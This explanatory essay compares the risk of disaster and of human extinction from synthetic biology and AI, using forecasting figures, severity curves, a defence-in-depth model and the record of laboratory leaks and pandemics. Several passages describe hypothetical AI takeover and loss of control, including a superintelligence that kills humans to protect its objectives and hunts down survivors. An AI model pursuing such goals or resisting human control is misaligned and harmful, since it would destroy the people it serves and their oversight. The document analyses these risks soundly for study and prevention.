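# The chance of disaster and the chance of existential catastrophe in synthetic biology and AI

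## What is the difference between a disaster and an existential catastrophe?

Researchers who study the largest risks to humanity distinguish disasters from existential catastrophes. A disaster may kill millions of people, or even most people, but it leaves survivors who rebuild. An existential catastrophe permanently ends humanity's prospects, either because nobody survives or because the survivors can never regain a future worth having. A technology may be likely to cause a disaster but very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, or the reverse. Synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts, devices and organisms) and artificial intelligence (AI) often serve as contrasting examples. On a common view, synthetic biology is more likely to cause a disaster, while AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

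Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put that view bluntly in an interview for The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014). He said it is "surprisingly hard" for most risks to cause extinction. A nuclear war would directly kill a fairly small part of the world's population, and fallout would kill some more. A nuclear winter, the cold and dark that follow when smoke from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere, might bring the toll to 90% or 95%, or to 99% on extreme assumptions, but some people would survive. He thought the same of pandemics, even very virulent ones. He thought AI was different because if it "went bad" and killed 95% of humans, the other 5% "would be extinguished soon after".

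Armstrong repeated the claim in Metro US's *Will the rise of artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?*, but there he said that nuclear war, epidemics and supervolcanoes could "really easily" kill 95% of people. In the other interview, he reached that toll for nuclear war only by adding a nuclear winter. The evidence does not support "easily". *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field, cites one modelling team's estimate of over 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, which is well over half of humanity but far below 95%, and a rival team that expects many fewer. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of people. This evidence does not affect Armstrong's main point, which is about what happens after 95% of people have died.

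A more careful statement appears in Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, where Armstrong wrote the chapter on the individual risks. If the goals of an extremely intelligent AI leave out the survival and value of humanity, the chapter argues, the system will have reason to build a world without humans, and so extinction is "more likely than lesser impacts". The summary of the same work holds that none of its twelve risks is likely to lead directly to the end of human life or to a collapse without recovery. The two statements fit together only if the summary is about overall probability and Armstrong is about what follows once such a machine exists and has the wrong goals. His claim is conditional, and it leaves open how likely the bad beginning is. (To Metro US he said only that he could not put the chance of disaster below 1%.)

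Armstrong told The Next Web that AI systems could become very intelligent and therefore very powerful, and that it is extremely hard to give such a system motives that lead to a safe outcome. In an example he called silly, a superintelligent anti-virus program told to keep viruses out of email might kill everyone and switch off every computer so that no more viruses would arrive. Unlike a pathogen, such a system would have a reason to pursue the last survivors. Armstrong thought the example typical because, he said, killing all humans would be a desirable outcome for a great many goals. His claim is a hypothesis that needs testing, and he did not explain in either interview how an AI system would keep running after it had killed the people who ran the power stations.

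### Levels of harm

People use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017), a critique of bioterrorism warnings, considers an attack that kills a million people. That would be by far the deadliest terrorist attack in history, but still about three orders of magnitude short of killing a tenth of humanity. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Seth Baum notes in his *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Global Challenges Foundation, which published Pamlin and Armstrong, sets it at 10% of the world's population, which today is more than eighty times as many deaths. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 17.4 million to 100 million people, enough to meet the first threshold but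 not the second.

Forecasters also need a time limit. In the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts), a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* questions whether anything in recorded history would qualify, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population but took decades. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if its population fell below 5,000.

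With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the levels compare as follows.

| Level of harm | Share of humanity dead | People still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 0.012% | 8.3 billion |
| 10 million deaths | 0.12% | 8.3 billion |
| 10% of humanity (830 million deaths) | 10% | 7.5 billion |
| 1 billion deaths | 12% | 7.3 billion |
| Armstrong's 95% | 95% | 415 million |
| Armstrong's 99% | 99% | 83 million |
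| Population below 5,000 | over 99.9999% | under 5,000 |
| Extinction | 100% | none |

The most practical meaning of "global catastrophe" is the tournament's threshold, the death of 10% of people within five years, because so many of the available forecasts depend on it. The exception is where a source sets a different threshold. A billion deaths would be only just above the 10% threshold, while a disaster that killed 95% of people would still leave more survivors than the current population of the United States. Harm below the threshold that reaches some stated level, such as a million deaths, is "serious harm".

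### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that every human being is dead. Existential catastrophe is a broader idea, and its standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and defined an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal. Such a risk threatens either to annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. His list of ways to go extinct suddenly includes both a badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered virus. He tried to rank the list by probability and put the superintelligence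 one place above the virus, but he offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

People can survive a "terminal" outcome in this scheme. Bostrom (2013) made this clearer in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which lists four classes of existential risk: humanity goes extinct, stagnates forever, reaches advanced technology in a hopelessly flawed way, or ruins good prospects later on. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists three in *The Precipice*: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

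Unrecoverable collapse means that civilisation falls and the survivors never rebuild it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level and never regaining advanced technology. Bostrom (2013) assumes by default that people would eventually rebuild, and asks anyone who proposes a permanent collapse to explain what would prevent recovery.

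In the remaining case, civilisation survives but people have lost the power to fix it. This case includes Ord's dystopia and most versions of an AI takeover. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies.

"Everyone dies" and "existential catastrophe" therefore describe different events. Greaves counts it as an existential catastrophe if a totalitarian government uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and most people live wretched lives from then on, even though the human population might be as large as ever. But if humans gradually give way to successors of their own making, such as genetically altered people or conscious machines, those successors might flourish for millions of years after the last *Homo sapiens* has died. Neither Greaves nor Bostrom would call this an existential catastrophe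 just because humans had died out, since they care about intelligent life having a good future, not about one biological species. The tournament's questions don't make an exception for flourishing successors. For estimates about this century, it is simplest to follow them and treat human extinction as always an existential catastrophe.

A disaster could kill billions without being an existential catastrophe, because the loss might not be permanent. To show why permanence matters, Bostrom's 2013 paper borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the surviving 1% could restart a history with perhaps a billion years still to run. Bostrom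 calculated that a billion people living at any one time, for a billion years, comes to about 10^16 lives of normal length.

Not everyone accepts this step. Greaves points out that it is natural for those who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but much less clearly so for those who think morality concerns only what is good or bad for particular people. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for existential catastrophe needlessly high and so demotes planetary-scale mass suffering to a lesser class. Bostrom's 2002 paper partly answers this by saying that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor, but a classification can still influence what people pay attention to, whatever its author intends.

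It is also hard to tell at the time whether a loss is permanent. Greaves notes that an observer just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not know whether it would last, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened. She leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the value one could reasonably have expected from the future, even if things later turn out better. Extinction is easier to define.

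### What counts as synthetic biology and as AI risk

"Synthetic biology" is an umbrella term, and *The Bioethicist* is right that much of the work it covers would not help a terrorist at all. The part that matters for mass death is the making of organisms that spread and do harm. The main danger is an engineered pandemic, caused by a pathogen that somebody has deliberately modified or constructed, whether it escapes by accident or an attacker releases it. A rebuilt smallpox or 1918 influenza virus counts, as do engineered pathogens that destroy food crops and "mirror bacteria". Mirror bacteria are synthetic cells built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses, so they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that a group of leading scientists called in 2024 for a halt to work towards them. Natural pandemics and the misuse of unmodified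 microbes do not count. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used plain bacterial culture when it sprayed anthrax in 1993, in what *The Bioethicist* describes as the only verified bioterrorist attacks aimed at mass casualties, and the attacks failed completely. The record of bioterrorism is therefore at best indirect evidence about synthetic biology.

ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe. First, people may use AI to fight more destructive wars, or AI may contribute to a military escalation that nobody wanted. Second, AI may advance other sciences, including biology, faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. Third, people may lose control of an artificial general intelligence, an autonomous system that can think and plan better than humans. Most discussion of extinction is about loss of control, and Armstrong's claim is only about that. Evidence for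 his claim would not apply to an AI-assisted war, which involves no AI system with the goal of finding the survivors. The two domains also overlap. A pandemic virus that terrorists design with the help of an AI model is both a biological disaster and an AI disaster, so adding the two probabilities counts it twice.

### Why "how dangerous is it?" has no single answer

An estimate of how dangerous a technology is depends on the level of harm being considered. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament organisers' summary, gives the chances that the forecasters assigned to disaster from any cause by 2100. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, at 20%, and the chance of extinction, meaning the death of nearly everyone, at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Extinction was therefore about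 a third as likely as catastrophe by the experts' figures, and a ninth as likely by the superforecasters'. This ratio can differ between technologies, so the technology more likely to cause a catastrophe can be less likely to cause extinction.

The period a risk estimate covers matters just as much. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year for human extinction from natural causes, which comes to about 1 in 8,700 over a century for the same hazard. This conversion doesn't work for synthetic biology and AI, because the yearly risk changes as the technology develops, so nobody can scale a figure for 2030 up to one for 2100.

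A forecast with a date can also be unclear about what has to happen by then. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord, whose main worry about climate change is that humanity's present actions could lock in a later disaster, more than that humanity will end this century. Similarly, if AI systems took lasting control in 2060 and the last human died in 2150, an existential catastrophe would have happened by 2100, but extinction would not.

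## How can the likelier disaster be the less likely cause of extinction?

For a technology to wipe out humanity, two things normally have to happen. It has to cause a disaster, and the disaster has to go on until nobody is left. The probability of extinction is therefore the product of two other probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(disaster) × P(extinction | disaster)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the conditional probability of extinction, the chance that a disaster of a stated size, once it happens, ends in extinction.

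Suppose Risk A has a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and 1% of the catastrophes it caused would end in extinction. Risk B has a 5% chance of causing one, but 30% of its catastrophes would end in extinction.

| | Chance of global catastrophe | Chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Risk B | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

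Although A is four times likelier than B to cause a global catastrophe, B is 7.5 times likelier to cause extinction because its conditional probability is thirty times A's. B would still be the likelier cause of extinction if its conditional probability were 5% instead of 30%, and at 4% the two risks would be equal. So anyone who thinks that synthetic biology resembles A and AI resembles B can conclude that AI is likelier to cause extinction if they have reason to think that the conditional probabilities differ by a larger factor than the chances of disaster, even without an exact figure for either conditional probability.

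The right-hand side of the formula is the probability that the disaster and extinction both happen, so it equals the probability of extinction only if extinction cannot happen without the disaster. A virus that kills everyone within a year must first kill a tenth of humanity, so for such a virus the two probabilities are equal. But a population might dwindle to extinction over many centuries without ever suffering a global catastrophe, and the formula leaves out that kind of extinction.

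Some real risks roughly resemble A. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental degradation are likely enough and large enough to strongly justify efforts to prevent them, but that it is unclear how plausibly they could cause human extinction. He therefore finds the formula's first factor worrying and its second very uncertain.

### The severity curve

The two-factor formula uses one level of harm as its dividing line, and a different line would give different factors. Engineers who study accidents avoid this problem by looking at every level at once. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) sets out the method. An analyst lists the things that could go wrong, gives each a probability and an amount of damage, and sorts the list from least to most damage. The analyst then adds up the probabilities from the worst scenario back. The running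 total at each scenario is the chance of damage at least that bad. A plot of these totals against damage is the severity curve.

TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with two possible accidents that cannot both happen. One kills 10 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and the other kills 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The yearly chance of at least 100 deaths is then 0.1%, and the chance of at least 10 deaths is 1.1%, because the larger accident counts towards both. A severity curve can therefore never rise as the harm gets worse. Statisticians call the curve the complementary cumulative distribution function. Some people prefer "the risk curve", according to an appendix to the National Academies' *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), on an American store for radioactive waste.

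An early official use was the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which compared predicted accidents at 100 nuclear power plants with fires, dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes and other hazards. The study estimated that the non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, but only about 1,000 times more likely to do very costly damage to property. The gap between the two sets of hazards was therefore about ten times smaller when the analysts measured property damage instead of deaths. They also had to estimate the nuclear risks without an accident record, because no commercial plant in the United States had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity.

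Human extinction has never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate its frequency. Kaplan and Garrick deal with this kind of problem by distinguishing frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from probability, which they treat as a measure of someone's state of knowledge. The far end of a severity curve for synthetic biology or AI, where extinction lies, can only be a probability in this sense. Two people who know different things can reasonably draw it differently, and Kaplan and Garrick recommend using a family of curves to show the analyst's uncertainty.

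A simpler approach is to multiply each event's probability by its severity and compare the results. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox define the risk from a threat this way in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, though they examine only the probability. Kaplan and Garrick think the definition is misleading because it can treat a rare, terrible event and a common, milder one as equal. A 10% chance of 10 million deaths and a 0.1% chance of a billion deaths both average a million deaths, but only the second involves a global catastrophe. They argue that one number is not enough to describe a risk and that "it takes a whole curve."

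### Where two curves cross

The table below also gives whole curves for risks A and B. The figures are again invented, and keep the values already used for global catastrophe and extinction. The last two columns give the probability that a disaster causes extinction, given that it has reached each level.

| Harm reaches at least | Risk A | Risk B | Chance of extinction from there, A | Chance of extinction from there, B |
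|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 60% | 8% | 0.3% | 19% |
| 10% of humanity dead | 20% | 5% | 1% | 30% |
| 50% of humanity dead | 4% | 3% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% of humanity dead | 0.5% | 2% | 40% | 75% |
| Extinction | 0.2% | 1.5% | – | – |

A's curve starts far above B's but falls much faster, and the two cross somewhere between 50% and 95% of humanity dead. Either can correctly be called more dangerous, depending on the death toll being considered, because A is the more likely source of harm below the crossing and B is above it.

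A's conditional probability of extinction rises from 0.3% to 40% down the column only because the definition of "disaster" changes, not because the risk does. The chance of disaster multiplied by the conditional probability of extinction is the same on every row (20% × 1% and 0.5% × 40% are both 0.2%), so any row can be used to calculate the chance of extinction, but a comparison between two risks has to use the same row for both. Suppose one researcher reports that 40% of A's disasters would end in extinction, counting only disasters that have already killed 95% of people, and another reports 30% for B, counting disasters that have killed 10%. B's disasters are more likely than A's to end in extinction on every row of the table, but a reader comparing these two figures would conclude the opposite.

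This mistake is easy to make with the published literature. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that some studies assess the threat of human extinction, others assess the threat of civilisational collapse or a global catastrophe, and some do not specifically consider severity. Seth Baum summarises his reply to them in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. According to his summary, their own minimum for an existential catastrophe is the collapse of civilisation. Baum argues that, wherever a study sets the minimum, the probability of existential catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds it. A study therefore has to assess how severe an event could become as well as how likely it is to begin.

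Extinction means that everyone dies, but nobody knows how many deaths, or how much destruction, would make a collapse unrecoverable. An estimate of the risk of unrecoverable collapse therefore has to allow for uncertainty about that threshold as well as about how bad the disaster will be.

### Starting, spreading and reaching the last people

Differences in how well our defences work against each threat could make one curve fall faster than another. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) splits the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own defence. First, a catastrophe has to get past prevention, because people usually avoid or discourage things that harm them. Once it is doing obvious damage, people try to contain it, so it has to outrun or disable their response before it can become global. Finally, people live all over the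 planet, some of them cut off for months at a time or with several years of stored food. To cause extinction, the catastrophe must kill all of them or stop the survivors from ever recovering. The paper calls this last defence resilience.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If "disaster" in the two-factor formula means a global catastrophe, its probability is c × g and the conditional probability of extinction is e. They define a global catastrophe loosely, as one severe enough that it might threaten the future of civilisation, but the probability can be split the same way using the 10% threshold.

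Risk A's 20% chance of global catastrophe might be the product of a 50% chance that a disaster starts and a 40% chance that it becomes global. A safeguard that halves one of the three factors has the following effects.

| Safeguard | Chance that a disaster starts | Chance of global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Prevention: halve c | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
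| Response: halve g | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Resilience: halve e | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |

All three safeguards halve the chance of extinction, but their other effects differ. Better security at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens is a form of prevention, and it lowers the figures in every column. Early detection of an outbreak is a form of response. It doesn't change the number of outbreaks, but it stops more of them from becoming global. A self-sufficient shelter may do nothing for most of the people a pandemic would kill, so it lowers only the figure in the last column, the chance of extinction. A government could therefore make extinction much less likely without making a global catastrophe any less likely.

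Some factors are hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, because people would have no smaller disaster to respond to first. For that risk, g is close to 1, and money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies than on lowering g.

They apply the same scheme to an engineered pandemic and to a hostile AI system. In the pandemic, terrorists release a virus. It spreads through many rounds of infection, so people have repeated chances to slow it down. Because infections grow exponentially, an early response can achieve far more than a late one. The virus also has to travel with its carriers to reach the last people. To cause extinction, it would have to be deadly enough, incubate long enough to spread everywhere before anyone noticed, and still reach submarine crews, people in shelters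 and isolated peoples.

In the AI case, which the authors call speculative, an AI system improves unexpectedly fast and kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. The harm may become global in one jump, which leaves few chances to respond. In the last stage, the system deliberately tries to kill everyone who is left, and it can anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them. If the scenario is possible at all, this is a good reason to expect a higher e than for the pandemic. Like Armstrong's claim, though, the scheme leaves open how likely such a system is, and the authors give no values for c, g or e for either risk.

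The three factors are also less independent than the formula suggests. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that they ignore interactions between the defences. In their example, traffic restrictions in a pandemic could slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment. Separate disasters can interact as well. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision between two planes on a runway. It happened only because a terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra traffic there, and the congestion had forced the planes off their usual separate routes. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might likewise cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. An estimate of e that counts only the people the first catastrophe kills directly will be too low.

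### Why the typical disaster is a poor guide

Up to this point each risk has had a single conditional probability of extinction, as if every disaster it could cause were equally dangerous. In practice the same technology can cause disasters of very different kinds. Suppose that 95% of the global catastrophes from some technology are of a common kind with a 0.01% chance of ending in extinction, while the other 5% are of a rare kind with a 20% chance. The average is

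0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.0095% + 1% ≈ 1.01%

The rare kind accounts for only 5% of disasters but about 99% of the extinction risk. A typical disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, about a hundredth of the average across all disasters. Studying typical disasters therefore reveals very little about a technology's extinction risk.

More research on typical disasters would not help much either. If the common kind were twice as dangerous as thought, the average would rise only from 1.01% to 1.02%. If the rare kind made up 2.5% of disasters instead of 5%, the average would fall by almost half, to 0.51%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how often the rare kind occurs and how deadly it is, which are the two quantities people have had the least chance to observe. Even twenty global catastrophes would have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of including none of the rare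 kind. This is one reason to be cautious about forecasts of extinction that extrapolate from past death tolls.

A safeguard that halves g leaves e unchanged only if it works equally well against every kind of disaster. If it stopped all the common disasters and none of the rare ones, it would prevent 95% of global catastrophes but less than 1% of the extinction risk, and a fifth of the remaining catastrophes would end in extinction. People could build such a safeguard by accident, since a response system based on experience with ordinary outbreaks may be good at stopping those and little else. A safeguard that stopped only the rare kind would prevent 5% of global catastrophes and about 99% of the extinction risk.

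Synthetic biology and AI could probably each cause several kinds of disaster, some more likely than others to end in extinction. An engineered virus could resemble a bad influenza, or an attacker could design it to spread unnoticed for months before it killed. An AI disaster could be a war that got out of hand, or a loss of control to a system with a reason to pursue survivors. Comparing an ordinary pandemic with a hostile superintelligence is therefore unfair, because it sets the common kind of disaster in one field against what may be the rare kind in the other. A fair comparison would include every kind of disaster in each field, weighted by how likely each kind is.

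The same arithmetic applies to doubts about the estimate itself. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their result assumes that their argument is sound. The theory, model or calculation might contain a mistake. Suppose experts calculate that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. They use the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

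If someone calculates that a pandemic has only a tiny chance of causing extinction, the chance that the calculation has left out the dangerous kind of pandemic may be much larger than that number. But this argument doesn't justify assuming the worst. In the example, the answer depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the calculation is flawed, and that figure needs to be justified too. Large estimates can also be wrong, and an error in an argument for a 30% chance of extinction could easily mean that the true figure is much lower.

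Critics of the Reactor Safety Study made a similar complaint, saying they were worried about accidents nobody had thought of. In response, Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a scenario labelled "other" to the list and asking what probability it deserves. They noted that one piece of evidence is always available, namely that nothing in this category has happened yet. This evidence is weak for extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe that an unlisted scenario had killed everyone.

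### Extinction without mass death

Some routes to extinction involve no sudden rise in deaths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention an environmental change that lowers the average number of viable offspring below the replacement rate. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the one before, a population of 8.3 billion would fall below 5,000 after 65 generations, or a little under 2,000 years at thirty years per generation. This could happen without anyone dying early, and so without a global catastrophe.

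Culture and politics could have the same result even more indirectly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "capability risk" for the permanent loss of an ability that a society needs to survive. Their example is a move to a social structure that cannot adapt to new circumstances. Hundreds or thousands of years later, such a society might die out in a crisis that a more flexible one would have survived. The important event would be the much earlier change in social structure, which happened when the death rate was normal.

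The full formula therefore has a second term:

P(extinction) = P(disaster) × P(extinction | disaster) + P(no disaster) × P(extinction | no disaster)

The second term is close to zero for a fast-moving virus, so leaving it out makes little difference, but it may be the only term that matters for slow cultural or political change. In that case, we can instead choose a different first event, such as "society permanently loses the ability to adapt", and estimate how likely it is and how likely extinction would be after it. If the new event can overlap with a global catastrophe, we should count the overlap only once.

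The choice matters for an AI takeover. In a third set of invented figures, the chance of a takeover is 4%. Half of the possible takeovers begin with a global catastrophe and have a 50% chance of ending in extinction. The other half kill nobody at first and have a 10% chance of ending in extinction later. The average across both halves is 30%. An analyst who starts from global catastrophe counts only the first half and puts the chance of extinction at 2% × 50% = 1%, while one who starts from the takeover counts both halves and gets 4% × 30% = 1.2%.

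The gap is much wider for existential catastrophe than for extinction. Most versions of an AI takeover count as existential catastrophes, so the second factor, the chance that a takeover leads to one, is close to 100%, and the overall chance is close to 4%. The analyst who looked only for mass death would have missed half of that risk. An estimate should therefore name both its first event and its final outcome.

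A severity curve based on deaths also misses harm that kills no one. For cases with more than one kind of damage, Kaplan and Garrick suggest replacing the curve with a surface. Their example, from a hearing on the transport of spent nuclear fuel by rail, gives the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. For AI, one axis could be the number of deaths and the other the share of important decisions that people have permanently lost the power to make. A peaceful takeover would be at zero on the first axis and near the top of the second.

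## How likely are synthetic biology and AI to cause serious harm?

The chances of disaster for risks A and B were made up. For biology, the natural place to look for real ones is the record of past accidents. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported leaks of pathogens from laboratories between 1901 and 2024, a little more than one every two years. People in the wider community fell ill in 56 of them, and at least one person died in 29. The list is broad, and includes a badly made polio vaccine that killed 10 people in the United States in 1955. It is probably far from complete, because the people responsible for a leak have good reason to keep quiet. For example, a report linking 37 polio cases to another American company's vaccine stayed confidential.

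### Accidents

The largest event on the list is the influenza pandemic of 1977. A type of influenza that had died out in people in 1957 reappeared in north-east China that May, reached the Soviet Union soon afterwards and then spread around the world. Its genes closely matched those of strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses change as they pass from person to person, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years should have had quite different genes. The most likely explanation is that someone had kept it in storage. The illness was mild, partly because many older people still had some immunity. Estimates of the worldwide death toll vary widely.

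Experts have argued about the origin too. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect their cooperation with them during the Cold War. By 2010 the idea of a laboratory release was widely accepted, but nobody has established how the virus got out. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives two likely routes, a laboratory accident and a trial of a live vaccine. Dhawan and colleagues lean towards a vaccine strain that researchers had only partly weakened. If it was a trial, doctors gave people the virus on purpose but meant no harm.

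The best-known accident at a weapons plant happened in 1979 in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. Deadly bacterial spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. The death toll is still uncertain. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and one article reported as many as a thousand. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the real cause only thirteen years later. Most of the victims lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant, and the outbreak did not spread further because the disease does not normally pass from person to person.

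In 1995 a mosquito-borne virus that mainly attacks horses infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. Many investigators suspected that the virus came from a laboratory, because it was identical to a strain that local laboratories used to make diagnostic materials. The evidence is not conclusive. Dhawan and colleagues write in one place that such laboratories were near the outbreak, but in another that there is no record of any close to where it began.

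### Attacks and weapons programmes

Deliberate use has a shorter record. Between the world wars, France, Britain, the Soviet Union, Canada and Japan all started offensive biological weapons programmes, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. Japan's Unit 731, led by the military doctor Shiro Ishii, murdered thousands of Chinese captives in experiments in Manchuria, but those deaths are weak evidence of how many people a biological weapon could kill in the open. The unit also attacked Chinese towns and villages, and historians still disagree about how many people died there.

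Terrorists have achieved much less. The Aum Shinrikyo attacks of 1993 killed nobody. In 2001, letters containing deadly spores killed five people in the United States. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* attributes the letters to a civilian employee of a US Army research institute, though the suspect died before he could stand trial.

An accident at an ordinary laboratory releases whatever the researchers were studying, usually a natural or weakened pathogen. Someone who wants to cause mass death can look for something worse, but is likely to have less skill and poorer equipment. A state weapons programme has both the intent and the means, and it can also have accidents. The Sverdlovsk accident, for example, released a pathogen produced as a weapon. These differences are a reason to expect the most lethal engineered pathogens to come from people who meant to make them, even if the release is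 accidental. Mirror bacteria are the main exception, because well-meaning scientists were working towards them.

None of these releases is known to have killed a million people. The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than that, but its origin remains unresolved. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues) cites a World Health Organization estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, that accident killed far more people than all the other leaks on the list combined; otherwise, laboratory accidents have so far been a minor cause of death.

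Excluding Japan's wartime attacks, humans caused zero, one or two epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people between 1901 and 2024. The two candidates are the 1977 influenza, if its toll was that high, and COVID-19, if it came from a laboratory. This gives a rough rate of 0%, 0.8% or 1.6% a year. Even zero events would not prove that the risk was negligible, because a constant risk of 2.4% a year would still have a 5% chance of producing none in 124 years. The risk has surely not been constant, since in 1901 nobody could have built a virus and there were far fewer laboratories from which one could escape.

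### How often do natural pandemics kill millions?

The statistics on natural pandemics are much better. Madhav and colleagues built a computer model and simulated the coming year 100,000 times. In each simulated year, new outbreaks could begin, with characteristics drawn at random from ranges based on past epidemics. The model then simulated their spread from place to place, accounting for travel, medical care and possible government measures. The resulting severity curve shows the share of simulated years that reach each death toll. For respiratory diseases, mainly influenza and new coronaviruses, the chances are as follows.

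| Deaths worldwide, at least | In one year | In 10 years | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 48% | 80% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 23% | 48% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

The yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 is somewhere between 2% and 4%, depending largely on how many people COVID-19 killed. Madhav and colleagues put it at 2–3%, which on their curve corresponds to a toll of roughly 20 to 35 million. They cite this estimate alongside the 6.5 million deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022. That toll is too low to match the estimate, since the curve gives a 4.2% chance of at least 10 million deaths, probably because the model also counts unreported deaths. Elsewhere in the chapter, they estimate that COVID-19 directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, and the curve gives about a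 4% yearly chance of a pandemic at least that deadly.

A method based on history gives a slightly lower figure. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compared the intensity of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, measured as the share of the world's population that died per year of the epidemic. Using the number of outbreaks since 2000, they calculated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once every 59 years, or 1.7% a year. They assumed that COVID-19 might have been eight times as intense without lockdowns and other measures, and they expect an epidemic of that intensity once every 209 years. An epidemic eight times as intense is therefore only about three and a half times rarer, so very large epidemics are less unusual than one might guess from the small ones.

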